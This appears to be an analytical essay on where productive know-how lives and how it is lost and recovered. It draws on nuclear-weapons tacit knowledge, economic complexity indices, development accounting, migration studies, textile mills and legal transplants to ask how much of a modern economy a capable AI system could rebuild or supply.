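In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, although people often say they can't be. They claim that designing a weapon takes judgement that designers hold in their heads and pass on to the next generation. If design stopped and the last designers had no successors, that judgement would disappear, whatever remained in the archives. A government that later wanted the weapon back would have to do something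 closer to reinventing it than to copying it.

Some of the evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and from what designers told researchers. According to an article in The Independent, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos during the war, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

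Later evidence supports their first step. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. When Livermore opened as the second American weapons laboratory, its staff had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. But Livermore was deliberately trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so the failures may reflect the difficulty of inventing as much as the difficulty of copying.

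The argument is weaker on how much difference uninvention would make. Dennis thinks a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. Countries that could not borrow the skill developed it again. The Soviet Union had detailed plans from a spy and still took four years, slightly longer than the original American project. But it also had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time, so the delay is evidence of missing industrial plant at least as much as of missing judgement.

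Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from the designers to the whole weapons programme, which he describes as a network of materials, skills, shared beliefs and institutions. The network breaks down unless somebody keeps funding it, recruiting for it and defending it politically, and it becomes harder to rebuild as more of these links are lost. But he grants that a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so, and more easily if it still ran nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines.

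### Recovery with everything else in place

Most of this is encouraging for the claim that a capable AI could rebuild what it lacks. NNSA made Fogbank again and came to understand it better than the original producers had. By 2007, better simulations had also made it realistic to replace Fogbank, which NNSA had thought indispensable seven years earlier, and Los Alamos expected to certify a substitute by the end of 2009. However, the sample makes recovery look more likely than it is, because auditors and journalists mostly write about abilities that somebody wanted back.

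However, each recovery repaired a single break in an industrial society that otherwise worked. The Fogbank team could buy chemicals and instruments, hire a building contractor and ask Congress for more money. The Huntsville engineers could borrow from museums, call a scanning company and consult retired Rocketdyne staff. Ritchie's remark about nuclear power stations applies generally. A lost industry is much easier to restore when a neighbouring one survives.

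An AI system that had to rebuild many industries at once would meet many such breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of processes work the first time from their written records, and that a product needs 500 of them. If failures are independent, about five processes will fail on average, and the chance that none will is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Teams may have to repair these faults one after another, because a factory cannot test a later step properly until the earlier ones supply it with good material. Faults can also be hard to isolate, since the cause of the Fogbank fault lay in one step and the damage appeared in another. NNSA took 18 months to get from the faulty Fogbank batches to a finished warhead. Five repairs of that length in sequence would take seven and a half years, and faster thinking would shorten only part of that time.

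## Where is the know-how of a modern economy held?

The team that revived Fogbank, the lost warhead material, could hire a building contractor who knew how to pour foundations and wire a factory, so nobody on the team needed to know how. In *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) built a theory of national income on this kind of dependence. They argue that productive know-how is spread across many people and firms, and that a country can make only what its combined capabilities allow.

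Hidalgo and Hausmann ask why income gaps between countries have widened when trade should let every country share the benefits of specialisation by buying what it doesn't make. In 1820 a country at the 95th percentile of income per head had about three times the income of one at the 5th, and by 2000 it had almost 18 times as much. They answer that some inputs, which they call capabilities, cannot be traded between countries. These include property rights, regulation, infrastructure and particular labour skills. A country can make a product if it has every capability the product requires, much as a child needs all the right bricks to build a Lego model. Since capabilities include institutions and physical capital as well as know-how, evidence that they matter does not by itself show that know-how does.

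### What one person can know

*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "personbyte" for the amount of knowledge that one person holds. A product that requires 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people, in one firm or in several. Universities have adapted to the same limit by offering far more subjects, while an American undergraduate degree still takes four years, as it did centuries ago. By 2010 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 840 occupations. In a hunter-gatherer society each member must know a great deal, but the whole group knows little more than any one of them. Hidalgo, quoted in Thought Economics, says that the knowledge of teams and firms also grows and then levels off, while society keeps learning because the leading teams change.

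Even a shirt takes expertise in design, cutting, sewing, marketing and finance. A shirt-maker can import cloth, and so benefit from what weavers know, but needs cutters and sewers on site. The factory also relies on electricity, clean water, roads and a port, which other organisations run. Hausmann and colleagues say that most productive knowledge is not in books or on the internet, and that it comes more from years of experience than from schooling. They take this as a premise and do not measure how much of the knowledge people could write down.

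A country cannot make up for a missing skill with more of another. In *Knowledge is non-fungible*, Hidalgo (2022) imagines a surgeon and a pianist changing places halfway through an operation and a concert. Both the operation and the concert fail, although both people are highly skilled. For the same reason, he argues, a few missing pieces of know-how can ruin the transfer of a whole industry.

Hausmann and colleagues compare capabilities to letters in Scrabble and products to the words a player can spell with them. White and Cheston (2024), in *Digging into Data*, report that three letters make four words, four make nine, and ten make 595. One more capability is therefore worth much more to a country that already has many.

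### From export records to an index

Nobody has a list of the world's capabilities, so Hidalgo and Hausmann infer them from what countries export. They start with a matrix that has a row for each country and a column for each product. The entry M(c,p) is 1 if product p makes up at least as large a share of country c's exports as it does of world trade, and 0 otherwise. Economists call the ratio of these two shares revealed comparative advantage. In 2010 soybeans were 0.35% of world trade and 7.8% of Brazil's exports, a ratio of about 22, so Brazil's entry for soybeans is 1.

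The sum of a row is the country's diversity, d(c) = Σₚ M(c,p), or how many products it exports. The sum of a column is the product's ubiquity, u(p) = Σ꜀ M(c,p), or how many countries export it. Suppose that country A makes three products, B makes two of them and C makes one:

| | Bolts | Pumps | Turbines | Diversity | Average ubiquity of its products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
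| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Ubiquity | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |

Country A's products have ubiquities of 3, 2 and 1, which average 2. The average is 2.5 for country B and 3 for country C. Country A therefore makes the most products and, on average, the rarest, as one would expect if it had the most capabilities.

Rarity alone can mislead. Few countries export raw diamonds, but Hausmann and colleagues point out that Botswana and Sierra Leone export little else. If diamonds required many capabilities, those countries would make many other things. Diversity can mislead too, because a country may export many products simply because it has a large population. The method therefore uses each measure to correct the other, by repeated averaging. With k₀(c) = d(c) and k₀(p) = u(p), round n is:

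kₙ(c) = (1/d(c)) Σₚ M(c,p) kₙ₋₁(p)

kₙ(p) = (1/u(p)) Σ꜀ M(c,p) kₙ₋₁(c)

Each country's new score is the average of its products' previous scores, and each product's new score is the average of its makers' previous scores. In the first round, the countries' scores are the average ubiquities in the table, and the products' scores are the average diversity of their makers, which is 2 for bolts, 2.5 for pumps and 3 for turbines. In the second round, A's score is the average of those three numbers, 2.5, while B's is 2.25 and C's is 2. Two rounds later, the scores are about 2.38, 2.31 and 2.25. The gaps between these countries' scores shrink to a quarter of their size every two rounds, and all three scores approach 2⅓.

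The scores themselves soon stop distinguishing the countries, but the pattern of the gaps survives. Two rounds of averaging amount to multiplying the list of country scores by a matrix that records how far countries' exports overlap:

W(c,c′) = Σₚ M(c,p) M(c′,p) / (d(c) u(p))

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The first eigenvector of W gives every country the same score, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The second, the Economic Complexity Index, is the pattern of differences that fades most slowly under repeated multiplication by W. Its values for A, B and C are in the proportion 2, −1, −4. Researchers usually subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives A about 1.22, B 0 and C about −1.22. Swapping countries and products in the same procedure gives a Product Complexity Index.

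The correction makes a large difference with real data. Egypt and Switzerland each exported about 180 products in 2010. On average, 28 other countries exported Egypt's products, but only 19 exported Switzerland's, and the countries that shared Switzerland's products had more diverse exports. The index ranked Switzerland 3rd and Egypt 67th out of 128 countries. Chacua and Hartog (2026) reproduce the 2024 rankings in *Complexity*. Japan ranks first among countries and Chad last. Machinery for making semiconductors ranks second among products, and cocoa beans are at the bottom.

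### Growth and the next product

Hausmann and colleagues found that the index accounts for 78% of the variation in income per head among 75 countries with small exports of natural resources. That correlation could arise because wealth leads to complex exports, so later growth is a better test. They used 301 observations, each covering one country over one of the three decades from 1978 to 2008. Starting income, the change in natural-resource exports and worldwide conditions in each decade together explained 29% of the variation in growth rates. Adding the index raised this to 47%. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with growth about 1.9 percentage points a year faster. The index still predicted growth after they controlled for population, openness to trade and the concentration of exports.

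Countries also tend to add products related to those they already make. Two products count as related if the countries that export one often export the other. In 2007 Hidalgo, Hausmann and two co-authors mapped these relations as the "product space". Machinery and chemicals cluster in the centre, while raw materials lie at the edge and have few connections, so a country that exports mainly ore has few related products to move into. In Hidalgo's version of the word game, an economy moves from "log" to "goal", which needs one new letter, rather than to "camp", which needs four. Hidalgo and Hausmann also studied goods that countries barely exported in 1992 but exported on a significant scale by 2000. The diversity and rarity of a country's earlier exports predicted how rare its new ones would be.

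Hausmann and colleagues explain this as a chicken-and-egg problem. People don't learn to build turbines where there is no turbine industry, and turbine firms don't open where nobody knows how to build turbines. A product related to what a place already makes is easier to start making because fewer of the things it requires are missing. But we can't tell from relatedness alone whether two products require the same skills or, for example, only the same kind of port.

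Migration gives better evidence about skills, because migrants bring knowledge and contacts but not infrastructure such as ports. *Migration, Knowledge Diffusion and the Comparative Advantage of Nations* (Bahar and Rapoport, 2018) found that where immigration from countries that export a product is 10% higher, the host country is 2% more likely to begin exporting that product in the next ten years. The link appears stronger for highly skilled migrants. However, some migrants may have moved because they expected an industry to grow.

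This is less of a worry in *Migration and Knowledge Diffusion* (Bahar, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2024), because war drove the migrants out. Germany gave temporary protection to 700,000 refugees from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, and many had gone home by 2000. Exports grew more between the pre-war and post-war periods in industries with more returnees. Experienced managers and founders may bring an industry with them in a similar way. Chacua and Hartog draw on research into firms and entrepreneurs in regional economies to suggest that a place may need newcomers before it can move into new activities.

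### What the index measures

The main criticism is mathematical. Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017), in *Interpreting Economic Complexity*, showed that the index is equivalent to a standard method for dividing a network into two groups of similar members. The index places countries with similar exports close together on a line. It does not count capabilities or provide a refined measure of diversity. Multiplying each country's diversity by its unstandardised score and adding the results always gives zero. In the example, 3×2 + 2×(−1) + 1×(−4) = 0, even though A comes first on both measures. The index therefore shows that rich and poor countries export different kinds of goods, and know-how is only one possible reason.

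Mealy and colleagues also applied the method to jobs in American states. Lawyers, actors, journalists and software developers scored near the top, and welders, millwrights and machine setters near the bottom. States with high scores tended to be richer. But people learn welding largely by practice, while much of a journalist's output is text, so at least in these data, a high score cannot be taken as a sign of much unwritten know-how.

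Defenders of the economic complexity index have two replies. *Reinterpreting Economic Complexity* (2024) argues that the method groups countries and products jointly, which restores the link between them that the original work proposed. *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) derives the index from a model in which each economy has some probability of having each capability, and each activity has some probability of requiring it. In this model, the index rises with an economy's average level of capability, even when more than half of the capabilities are assigned at random.

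That answers the charge that the index is arbitrary, but it applies to real economies only if they resemble the model. A capability in the model can be a skill, a technology, an institution or a piece of infrastructure, so a low score could mean a shortage of engineers or of power stations.

Hidalgo and Hausmann checked skills more directly by using American employment data to count the occupations that go into each product. They found that countries with more diverse exports sell goods that require a wider range of occupations. They had to assume that other countries staff their industries as the United States does.

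Export records also leave out services, which do not pass through customs, and anything made only for the home market. Hausmann and colleagues added services and got almost the same scores, but their data had only 12 categories, one of which combined sea and air freight. In customs records, a finished phone counts as an export of the country that ships it, even if most of the know-how arrived inside imported parts.

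The correlation with growth has other possible explanations. Countries with complex exports may also have better schools, steadier governments or richer neighbours, any of which could speed up growth. Chacua and Hartog report that the index often predicts growth better than schooling or the quality of institutions does. But this may be because it reflects the same advantages more precisely, not because complexity causes growth.

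### When suppliers stop

An earthquake off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 made it possible to measure how much firms depend on one another from month to month, which export patterns can't show. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the losses from firm to firm. The earthquake, the tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident mainly hit four prefectures that produced 4.6% of Japan's output.

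Carvalho and colleagues used a credit agency's records of the suppliers and customers of hundreds of thousands of firms. They excluded firms headquartered in the four prefectures and sorted the rest by how many links separated them from a firm in the disaster area. Firms at least five links away were the comparison group. In the year after the earthquake, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower among direct customers of firms in the disaster area than in the comparison group, and 3.1 points lower among direct suppliers. It was 2.8 points lower among the customers' customers and 2.1 points lower among firms four links down the chain.

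Power cuts do not explain the pattern, because it also appeared in western Japan, where the grid runs at a different frequency and the electricity supply held up. The effect almost vanished when the researchers replaced the real network with a random one.

Most of these firms still had their engineers, manuals and machines, but they lacked a part they needed or a buyer for the parts they made. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. In their model, the loss would have been 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had no supply links with firms elsewhere, so the links more than doubled the loss.

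Still, the economy coped fairly well. National industrial production fell by 13.4% in April 2011, but a year after the earthquake it was growing at its earlier rate. An earlier version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the affected areas tended to form new business links. They could do so because, as with Fogbank, the rest of the country's industry was intact.

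### One system with thousands of specialities

One person can hold only a limited amount of know-how, called a personbyte, but a single AI model can hold the written knowledge of many trades. If society divides its know-how because each brain can hold so little, such a model makes part of that division unnecessary. Much of a firm's work is bringing together people who know different things, and a model with all of that knowledge could greatly reduce this work. It might also reveal connections between trades, such as the one between lasers and radar transmitters.

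Such a system would also make some expertise easier to import. Hidalgo and Hausmann list labour skills among the inputs that cannot be imported, but an AI system can deliver the codified part of those skills anywhere with a network connection. A town without turbine engineers could start a turbine works before anyone there had trained in the field, which would ease the chicken-and-egg problem.

How much this would help depends on how many of the missing capabilities are expertise of this kind. Suppose each product requires 20 capabilities, and a country has an independent 80% chance of possessing each. It can make 0.8²⁰ of the products, or about 1%. If an AI system supplies ten of the 20, the share rises about ninefold to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The country still can't make almost nine in ten products, because it lacks a reliable grid, specialised equipment or a nearby toolmaker. The assumption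 that a product requires every capability is probably too strict, since firms often find substitutes, as many in Japan did.

Local experience would also be missing at first. A plant manager learns which furnace runs hot and which supplier's castings tend to crack, and general training doesn't cover this because it is specific to one site. With enough sensors, an AI system might learn it faster than a new manager would, but only after the furnace was running and castings were arriving.

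## How much of the gap between rich and poor countries do machines explain?

A country needs both engineers and power stations to make turbines, so its export records cannot show how much each contributes. Development accounting is cruder, but it separates the two. Economists take each country's output, physical capital and schooling in a given year, and calculate how much two countries' output would differ if only their physical capital or only their schooling were different. This directly tests whether a rich country's power lies mainly in its machines and buildings.

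### Splitting a 35-fold gap

Hall and Jones (1999), in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker*, applied the method to 127 countries, using data for 1988. They assumed that a country's output Y depends on its physical capital K, its number of workers L, the human capital of an average worker h, and its productivity A:

Y = K^α × (A h L)^(1−α)

The exponent α is roughly the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, about 1/3 in developed countries. Human capital is the amount of work a person does compared with someone who never went to school, and Hall and Jones estimated it from the higher wages that schooling brings. On their scale, someone with twelve years of schooling counts as about 3.4 unschooled workers.

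Dividing both sides by Y^α, raising them to the power 1/(1−α) and dividing by L gives output per worker:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × A

With α = 1/3, the exponent on K/Y is 1/2, so four times as much capital per unit of output only doubles output per worker. Economists cannot measure A directly, so they calculate it as the number that makes the two sides equal, which is why they call it the residual. It is one version of total factor productivity, the part of output that measured capital and labour do not explain.

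In 1988 an average worker in the United States produced about 35 times as much as one in Niger. Hall and Jones found that capital contributed a factor of 1.5 to this gap, schooling 3.1 and productivity 7.7. The pattern was similar when they compared the five richest countries with the five poorest. Output per worker was about 32 times higher in the richest five, with capital contributing a factor of 1.8, schooling 2.2 and productivity 8.3.

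Some of their other results, as ratios to the American figures, are:

| | Output per worker | Due to capital | Due to schooling | Due to productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Soviet Union | 0.42 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| India | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| China | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

The Soviet Union had more capital per unit of output than the United States and still produced less than half as much per worker. With American productivity, China would have produced more than half as much per worker as the United States instead of 6%. But the residual also implies that Italy in 1988 was 21% better than the United States at using its workers and machines. Few people would say that was true, so the residual must contain a good deal of error.

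### Capital follows productivity

Hall and Jones compared capital with output instead of with the number of workers because higher productivity itself leads to more capital. If a country's productivity doubles and it goes on investing the same share of its income, its capital will eventually double too, and they count the extra capital as a result of the higher productivity. That is sensible for explaining why countries are rich in the long run, but it doesn't show what an AI system that lacked machines could produce before it had built them.

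For that purpose it is better to write the same production function in terms of capital per worker:

Y/L = (K/L)^α × (h A)^(1−α)

A factor of 1.5 from capital means that the United States had about 1.5², or 2.25, times as much capital per unit of output as Niger. Since it also had 35 times the output per worker, it had nearly 80 times as much capital per worker. Measuring capital per worker instead, with the same data and assumptions about production, raises its contribution to about 4.3, the cube root of 80. The contribution of schooling falls to about 2.1 and that of productivity to about 3.9, so capital becomes the largest of the three factors.

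The claim that machines explain little of the gap therefore holds only once a country has had time to build as many machines as its productivity will support. Until then, a shortage can reduce its output by three-quarters.

In the survey *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences*, Caselli (2004) uses capital per worker and still finds that inputs leave much of the gap unexplained. Among 94 countries in 1996, the country at the 90th percentile produced 21 times as much per worker as the one at the 10th. If all of them had used their capital and schooling equally efficiently, the ratio would have been 7. Caselli reports that inputs explain 34% of the gap, since 7 is about a third of 21. One could equally say that inputs contribute a factor of 7 and efficiency a factor of 3, which makes inputs look much more important. Using a different measure, Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare, in *The Neoclassical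 Revival in Growth Economics*, attribute half or more of the differences among 98 countries to productivity.

The residual, which Caselli calls a "measure of our ignorance", may include physical capital that statisticians measured badly. They value capital by what a country spent on it, so a fence to keep out thieves counts as much as a loom of the same price, although, as Hall and Jones point out, the fence produces nothing. Caselli found that poor and rich countries buy very different kinds of equipment, and thought that the resulting differences in quality might explain a great deal. The method also does not show what causes what. Workers may become more productive by using modern machines, in which case part of the residual (A) is really a benefit of capital (K).

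### Workers who change countries

Years of schooling are also a poor measure of what people know, because they leave out the quality of the school, experience at work and health. Migrants' wages help avoid this problem, because a worker who moves to the United States brings her skills with her but leaves her country's machines, firms and laws behind. Skills would explain none of the gap in output per worker if her wage rose by the whole gap, and all of it if her wage did not rise at all.

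Hendricks and Schoellman (2017), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, compared immigrants' wages before and after they moved to the United States, mainly using a survey of people who received permanent residence there in 2003. They had both wages for 2,006 immigrants and adjusted them for differences in the cost of living. The average wage of those from the poorest countries rose from $2.82 an hour to $8.91, or 3.2 times as much. Output per worker in the United States was about 32 times that in their home countries. Hendricks and Schoellman compare logarithms because the effects of country and human capital multiply. The logarithm of 3.2 is about a third of the logarithm of 32, so the change of country accounts for about a third of the gap and the workers' own human capital for the other two-thirds.

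For countries with less than a quarter of American output per worker, they estimate that human capital explains about 60% of the gap, with a plausible range from one-half to two-thirds. Hall and Jones attributed about a fifth of the typical gap to schooling. If 60% were right for Niger, human capital would contribute a factor of about 8.4 to the 35-fold gap. The factor for physical capital would stay at 1.5, and the factor for productivity would fall from 7.7 to about 2.8.

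The method's weakest point is that immigrants may not be able to use all their skills in a new country. Most of them moved into lower-paid occupations, so their American wages may understate their abilities. Adjusting for this lowers the human capital share to about half. The method also assumes that employers in both countries pay workers what they add to output. The estimate depends on which migrants are studied, and in surveys of less educated migrants, mostly from Mexico, human capital explained only 38% of the gap.

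Even so, the study attributes to workers' expertise a large part of the gap that had been left in the unexplained residual. This makes it look more likely that a capable machine could help close the gap. Nobody knows how to transfer an unexplained factor to a poor country, but much of a worker's expertise is codified, and some of the rest can be learned by practice.

### Lancashire machines in Bombay

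The cotton industry of 1910 was close to a natural experiment, because mills in very different countries used much the same machines. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, Clark (1987) found that one New England worker did as much work as 1.5 British, 2.3 German or nearly 6 Greek, Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers. Lancashire firms supplied most of the machinery outside North America, along with manuals that gave operating speeds. They even shipped the first Indian mills the stones the machines stood on. Many of the people in charge were British too, including 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers in 1895.

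Clark measured efficiency by how many machines each worker looked after, counting spindles as fractions of a loom. Each worker looked after the equivalent of 2.97 looms in New England, 2.04 in England and 0.48 in China. North America had begun to use automatic looms, which somewhat inflates the New England figure but does not affect the difference between England and China.

Clark argues that low wages do not explain why Chinese mills hired more people, even though they paid only about 11% of the English wage. Extra workers waste money, however little they are paid, unless they save something else, which they could have done by getting more cloth out of each machine. But mills in low-wage countries generally got no more output per machine-hour than British mills, and often got less. Even if each Chinese machine had produced 15% more, this would have justified only about a seventh of the extra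 workers. Poor cotton, which breaks more often, does not explain them either, because mills in poor countries had just as many surplus workers in jobs that the quality of the cotton did not affect, such as taking full spools off the machines.

Workers' inexperience explains even less of the gap. Clark estimates at most 8% of the difference between China and New England. The mills of the American South grew almost as fast as China's by hiring hill farmers who had never seen a factory, and their workers tended more machines than English workers did.

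Clark then asks whether the workers themselves were less capable. More than a quarter of the workers in the northern American mills were Poles, Portuguese, Greeks or Italians, and mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many people per machine. He concludes that the cause lay in the local environment, though he admits he cannot say what it was. Part of the cause was that workers refused to run more machines. Those in one Bombay mill told a visitor they would not do so when so many men were looking for work, and an attempt to make mill hands take on more machines led to a large strike in 1928.

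This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the modern evidence from migrants, which attributes most of the gap to people. Some of the conflict comes from the kind of work. Most jobs in a cotton mill required little skill, and Hendricks and Schoellman also found that the least educated migrants gain most from moving. But some of it may come from Clark's method. He had no data on wages before migration, so he compared immigrants' earnings in America and found little difference by country of origin. Hendricks and Schoellman show that migrants from poor countries are more exceptional among their compatriots than migrants from rich countries are, at least today, so such a comparison will understate differences in skill between countries. Clark considered this objection but thought the selection would have to be implausibly strong to explain his results.

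Whatever the cause, machines, written instructions and experienced British managers together were not enough to bring English efficiency to Bombay. This suggests that an AI system might not make a poor country rich just by delivering designs and equipment. The problem would matter much less if the AI system ran the mills without workers.

### Free advice for weaving firms

A century later, the economists Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested whether better management could raise productivity in the same industry. In *Does Management Matter?*, they arranged free consulting for 17 large Indian textile firms, chosen at random, with 28 plants between them. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 of the plants. At 14 of those, they stayed another four months to help managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and keeping track of stock. The other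 six served as the control group.

Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that defects fell by about half and annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. Within three years, the firms that had received the full advice had opened more plants. Lack of information was the main reason the owners had not adopted these practices earlier. Some had never heard of them, and others did not believe they would be profitable.

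In this case, part of the residual was codified knowledge that an outsider could deliver in five months, and an AI system could presumably deliver it more cheaply. It was a small part, since a 17% gain closes little of the gap in the table above, where American productivity was nearly four times India's. The size of the gain is also uncertain because few weaving firms took part.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back nine years after the experiment and found, in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still much better managed than the control plants. Managers had left, and directors did not have enough time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the follow-up gives a 26.7% rise in looms per employee,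 but Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in an earlier brief with the same title, found that neither the increase in looms nor the fall in the number of workers was statistically significant.

Good management, then, needs somebody to keep it going. An AI manager would not resign or run short of attention, so it could prevent this kind of loss, but the owner would still have to be willing to let it run the plant.

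### Factories lost and rebuilt

War is the opposite case, in which a country loses machines and buildings but keeps many of its people and organisations. West Germany and Japan, the usual examples, were in ruins in 1945 and among the fastest-growing economies in the world ten years later.

After the Second World War, Japan's government estimated that the country had lost about a quarter of its national wealth. In Hall and Jones's production function, losing a quarter of the capital stock alone lowers output by about 9%, because 0.75^(1/3) is about 0.91. But in 1946 Japanese industry produced only about 30% of what it had in the mid-1930s. Most of the collapse must have had other causes, such as the loss of imported raw materials, the end of military orders and the breakdown of the wartime system for allocating supplies. Output per head had returned to its pre-war level by about the mid-1950s.

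West Germany lost less industrial capital in the war than photographs of its cities suggest. The economic historian Werner Abelshauser has argued that it had slightly more in 1948 than in 1936, because investment before and during the war outweighed the bombing and the Allies' later removal of equipment. Yet in 1947 its industry produced only about 40% as much as in 1936. Factories were short of coal, the railways were in bad repair, and firms hoarded goods because price controls and a nearly worthless currency made selling them pointless. Output rose quickly after the currency reform of June 1948 and passed the 1936 level within about two years. So the German recovery mostly shows that machines produce far less when supply chains and money stop working, and that output can recover quickly once those are restored.

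The bombed cities of Japan are a cleaner test, since some lost far more than others under the same government and currency. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied them in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). American bombers had destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities. The cities that had shrunk most grew fastest afterwards, and within about 15 years most had regained their pre-war share of the country's population. In a later study, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city also regained its share of manufacturing and the particular industries it had before the war.

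This could be evidence that know-how survived the fires, since the returning workers and owners knew how to run those industries. Davis and Weinstein emphasise geography instead. A good harbour remains good after an air raid, and would attract shipyards even if every shipbuilder were new. The cities also rebuilt with materials, food and money from the rest of Japan and from American aid.

The standard model of economic growth gives a rough idea of how fast capital would come back without such help. Suppose a country loses nearly all its capital but keeps its skills and productivity, and invests a constant share of its output. The ratio of capital to output then moves towards its normal level at a rate of (1−α)(n + g + δ) a year, where α is capital's share of income, n the growth of the workforce, g the growth of productivity and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. With α at one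 third and Hall and Jones's figures of 6% for δ and 3% for n + g, the rate is 6%. The ratio would be back to half its normal value after about 12 years. Since output depends on the square root of the ratio, output would then be at 71% of its normal path.

### Starting with almost no machines

These comparisons count against the view that machines are the main store of human power. A country with machines stays fairly poor if it lacks the skills and organisation to use them, and countries with those skills and organisation usually acquire the machines. An AI system that could supply the skills and organisation would therefore have the more valuable part. In the version of the accounts based on capital per worker, giving Niger American levels of human capital and productivity would raise its output about eightfold without any new machines.

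Nobody knows how much of that productivity an AI system could supply. Some of it comes from scheduled maintenance and stock control, which consultants have taught in a few months. Some depends on overcoming whatever kept English methods from working in Bombay. Hall and Jones attribute most of it to institutions and government policies, which an adviser can describe but not enforce.

The estimates are also least reliable for an AI system that would have to start with hardly any physical capital. Every country in the data, even Niger, has roads, vehicles and tools, and can import what it does not make. Hall and Jones's production function assumes that skill can replace machines fairly easily. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, to 1, and a lower number means replacement is harder. Caselli thinks the true value of this elasticity may be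 the most important open question in the field, because if it is low enough, differences in capital and schooling explain most of the gap between countries after all.

The assumed elasticity of substitution between capital and labor makes little difference when comparing Italy with the United States, but a large one for a country with almost no capital. An economy with American skills and productivity but only 1% of American capital per worker would produce about 22% as much per worker as the United States if the elasticity were 1, and about 3% if it were one-half. In the second case, it would have to feed its people and build all its new machines out of that 3%.

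## Can laws and political institutions be copied into a new society?

Hall and Jones attributed the productivity gap largely to institutions, whose written part is easy to copy. Anyone can download the German civil code, and large language models have probably been trained on several translations of it. A machine could quickly give any country the text of Swiss law, but the text is only part of the institution.

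### From a legal text to a working law

Suppose two countries have the same contract law, word for word. A mill in each country sells cloth for $100,000 and gives the buyer 90 days to pay. In the first country, courts make 95% of defaulting buyers pay. Buyers gain little by refusing, so most pay without a lawsuit, and the mill can safely give credit to strangers. In the second country, courts make only 10% pay. The mill there would recover an average of $10,000 from a buyer who cheated, so it demands cash or sells only to relatives and old customers. Few people bring cases, so lawyers and judges get little practice and the courts stay bad.

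In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, a paper based on his Nobel lecture in economics, Acemoglu (2025) counts both the enforcement of laws and the way people interpret them as part of a country's institutions.

Interpretation matters because even a simple rule leaves many cases unclear. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, give the example of a law against stealing. A judge must decide whether it covers a herder who overgrazes a common pasture, or someone who takes something intending to return it. Where land is communal, the judge's answer may differ from what the law's drafters had in mind. In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators dropped a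 rule that new corporations needed state approval, then introduced one at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed theirs. The legislative records contain no reason for either change.

### Borrowed law in 39 countries

Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether the way a country acquires its law affects how well the law works. They studied 49 non-socialist countries. Ten, including England, France, Germany and the United States, had developed their formal law largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They called a transplant "receptive" if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. Settler colonies could qualify because the settlers brought their law with them and took power by force from the people already living there.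 Eleven transplants were receptive and 28 were not.

To measure how well the law worked, which they call legality, they used survey ratings from 1980 to 1995. Each country had a mark out of ten for the efficiency of its judiciary, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, and safety from expropriation and from broken contracts. They combined the marks as follows:

Legality = 0.381 × judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken contracts

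The weights come from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that captures the most variation in them. Here, the sum captures 85% of that variation.

Unreceptive transplants scored about 3 points lower on legality than comparable countries, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants did as well as the countries that had written their own law. Lower legality went with lower income, and an unreceptive transplant is estimated to reduce income per head by about 63% (an effect of about −1 on its logarithm). Yet the laws on the books hardly differed. Berkowitz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in 19 of 22 comparisons of legal protections for shareholders and creditors.

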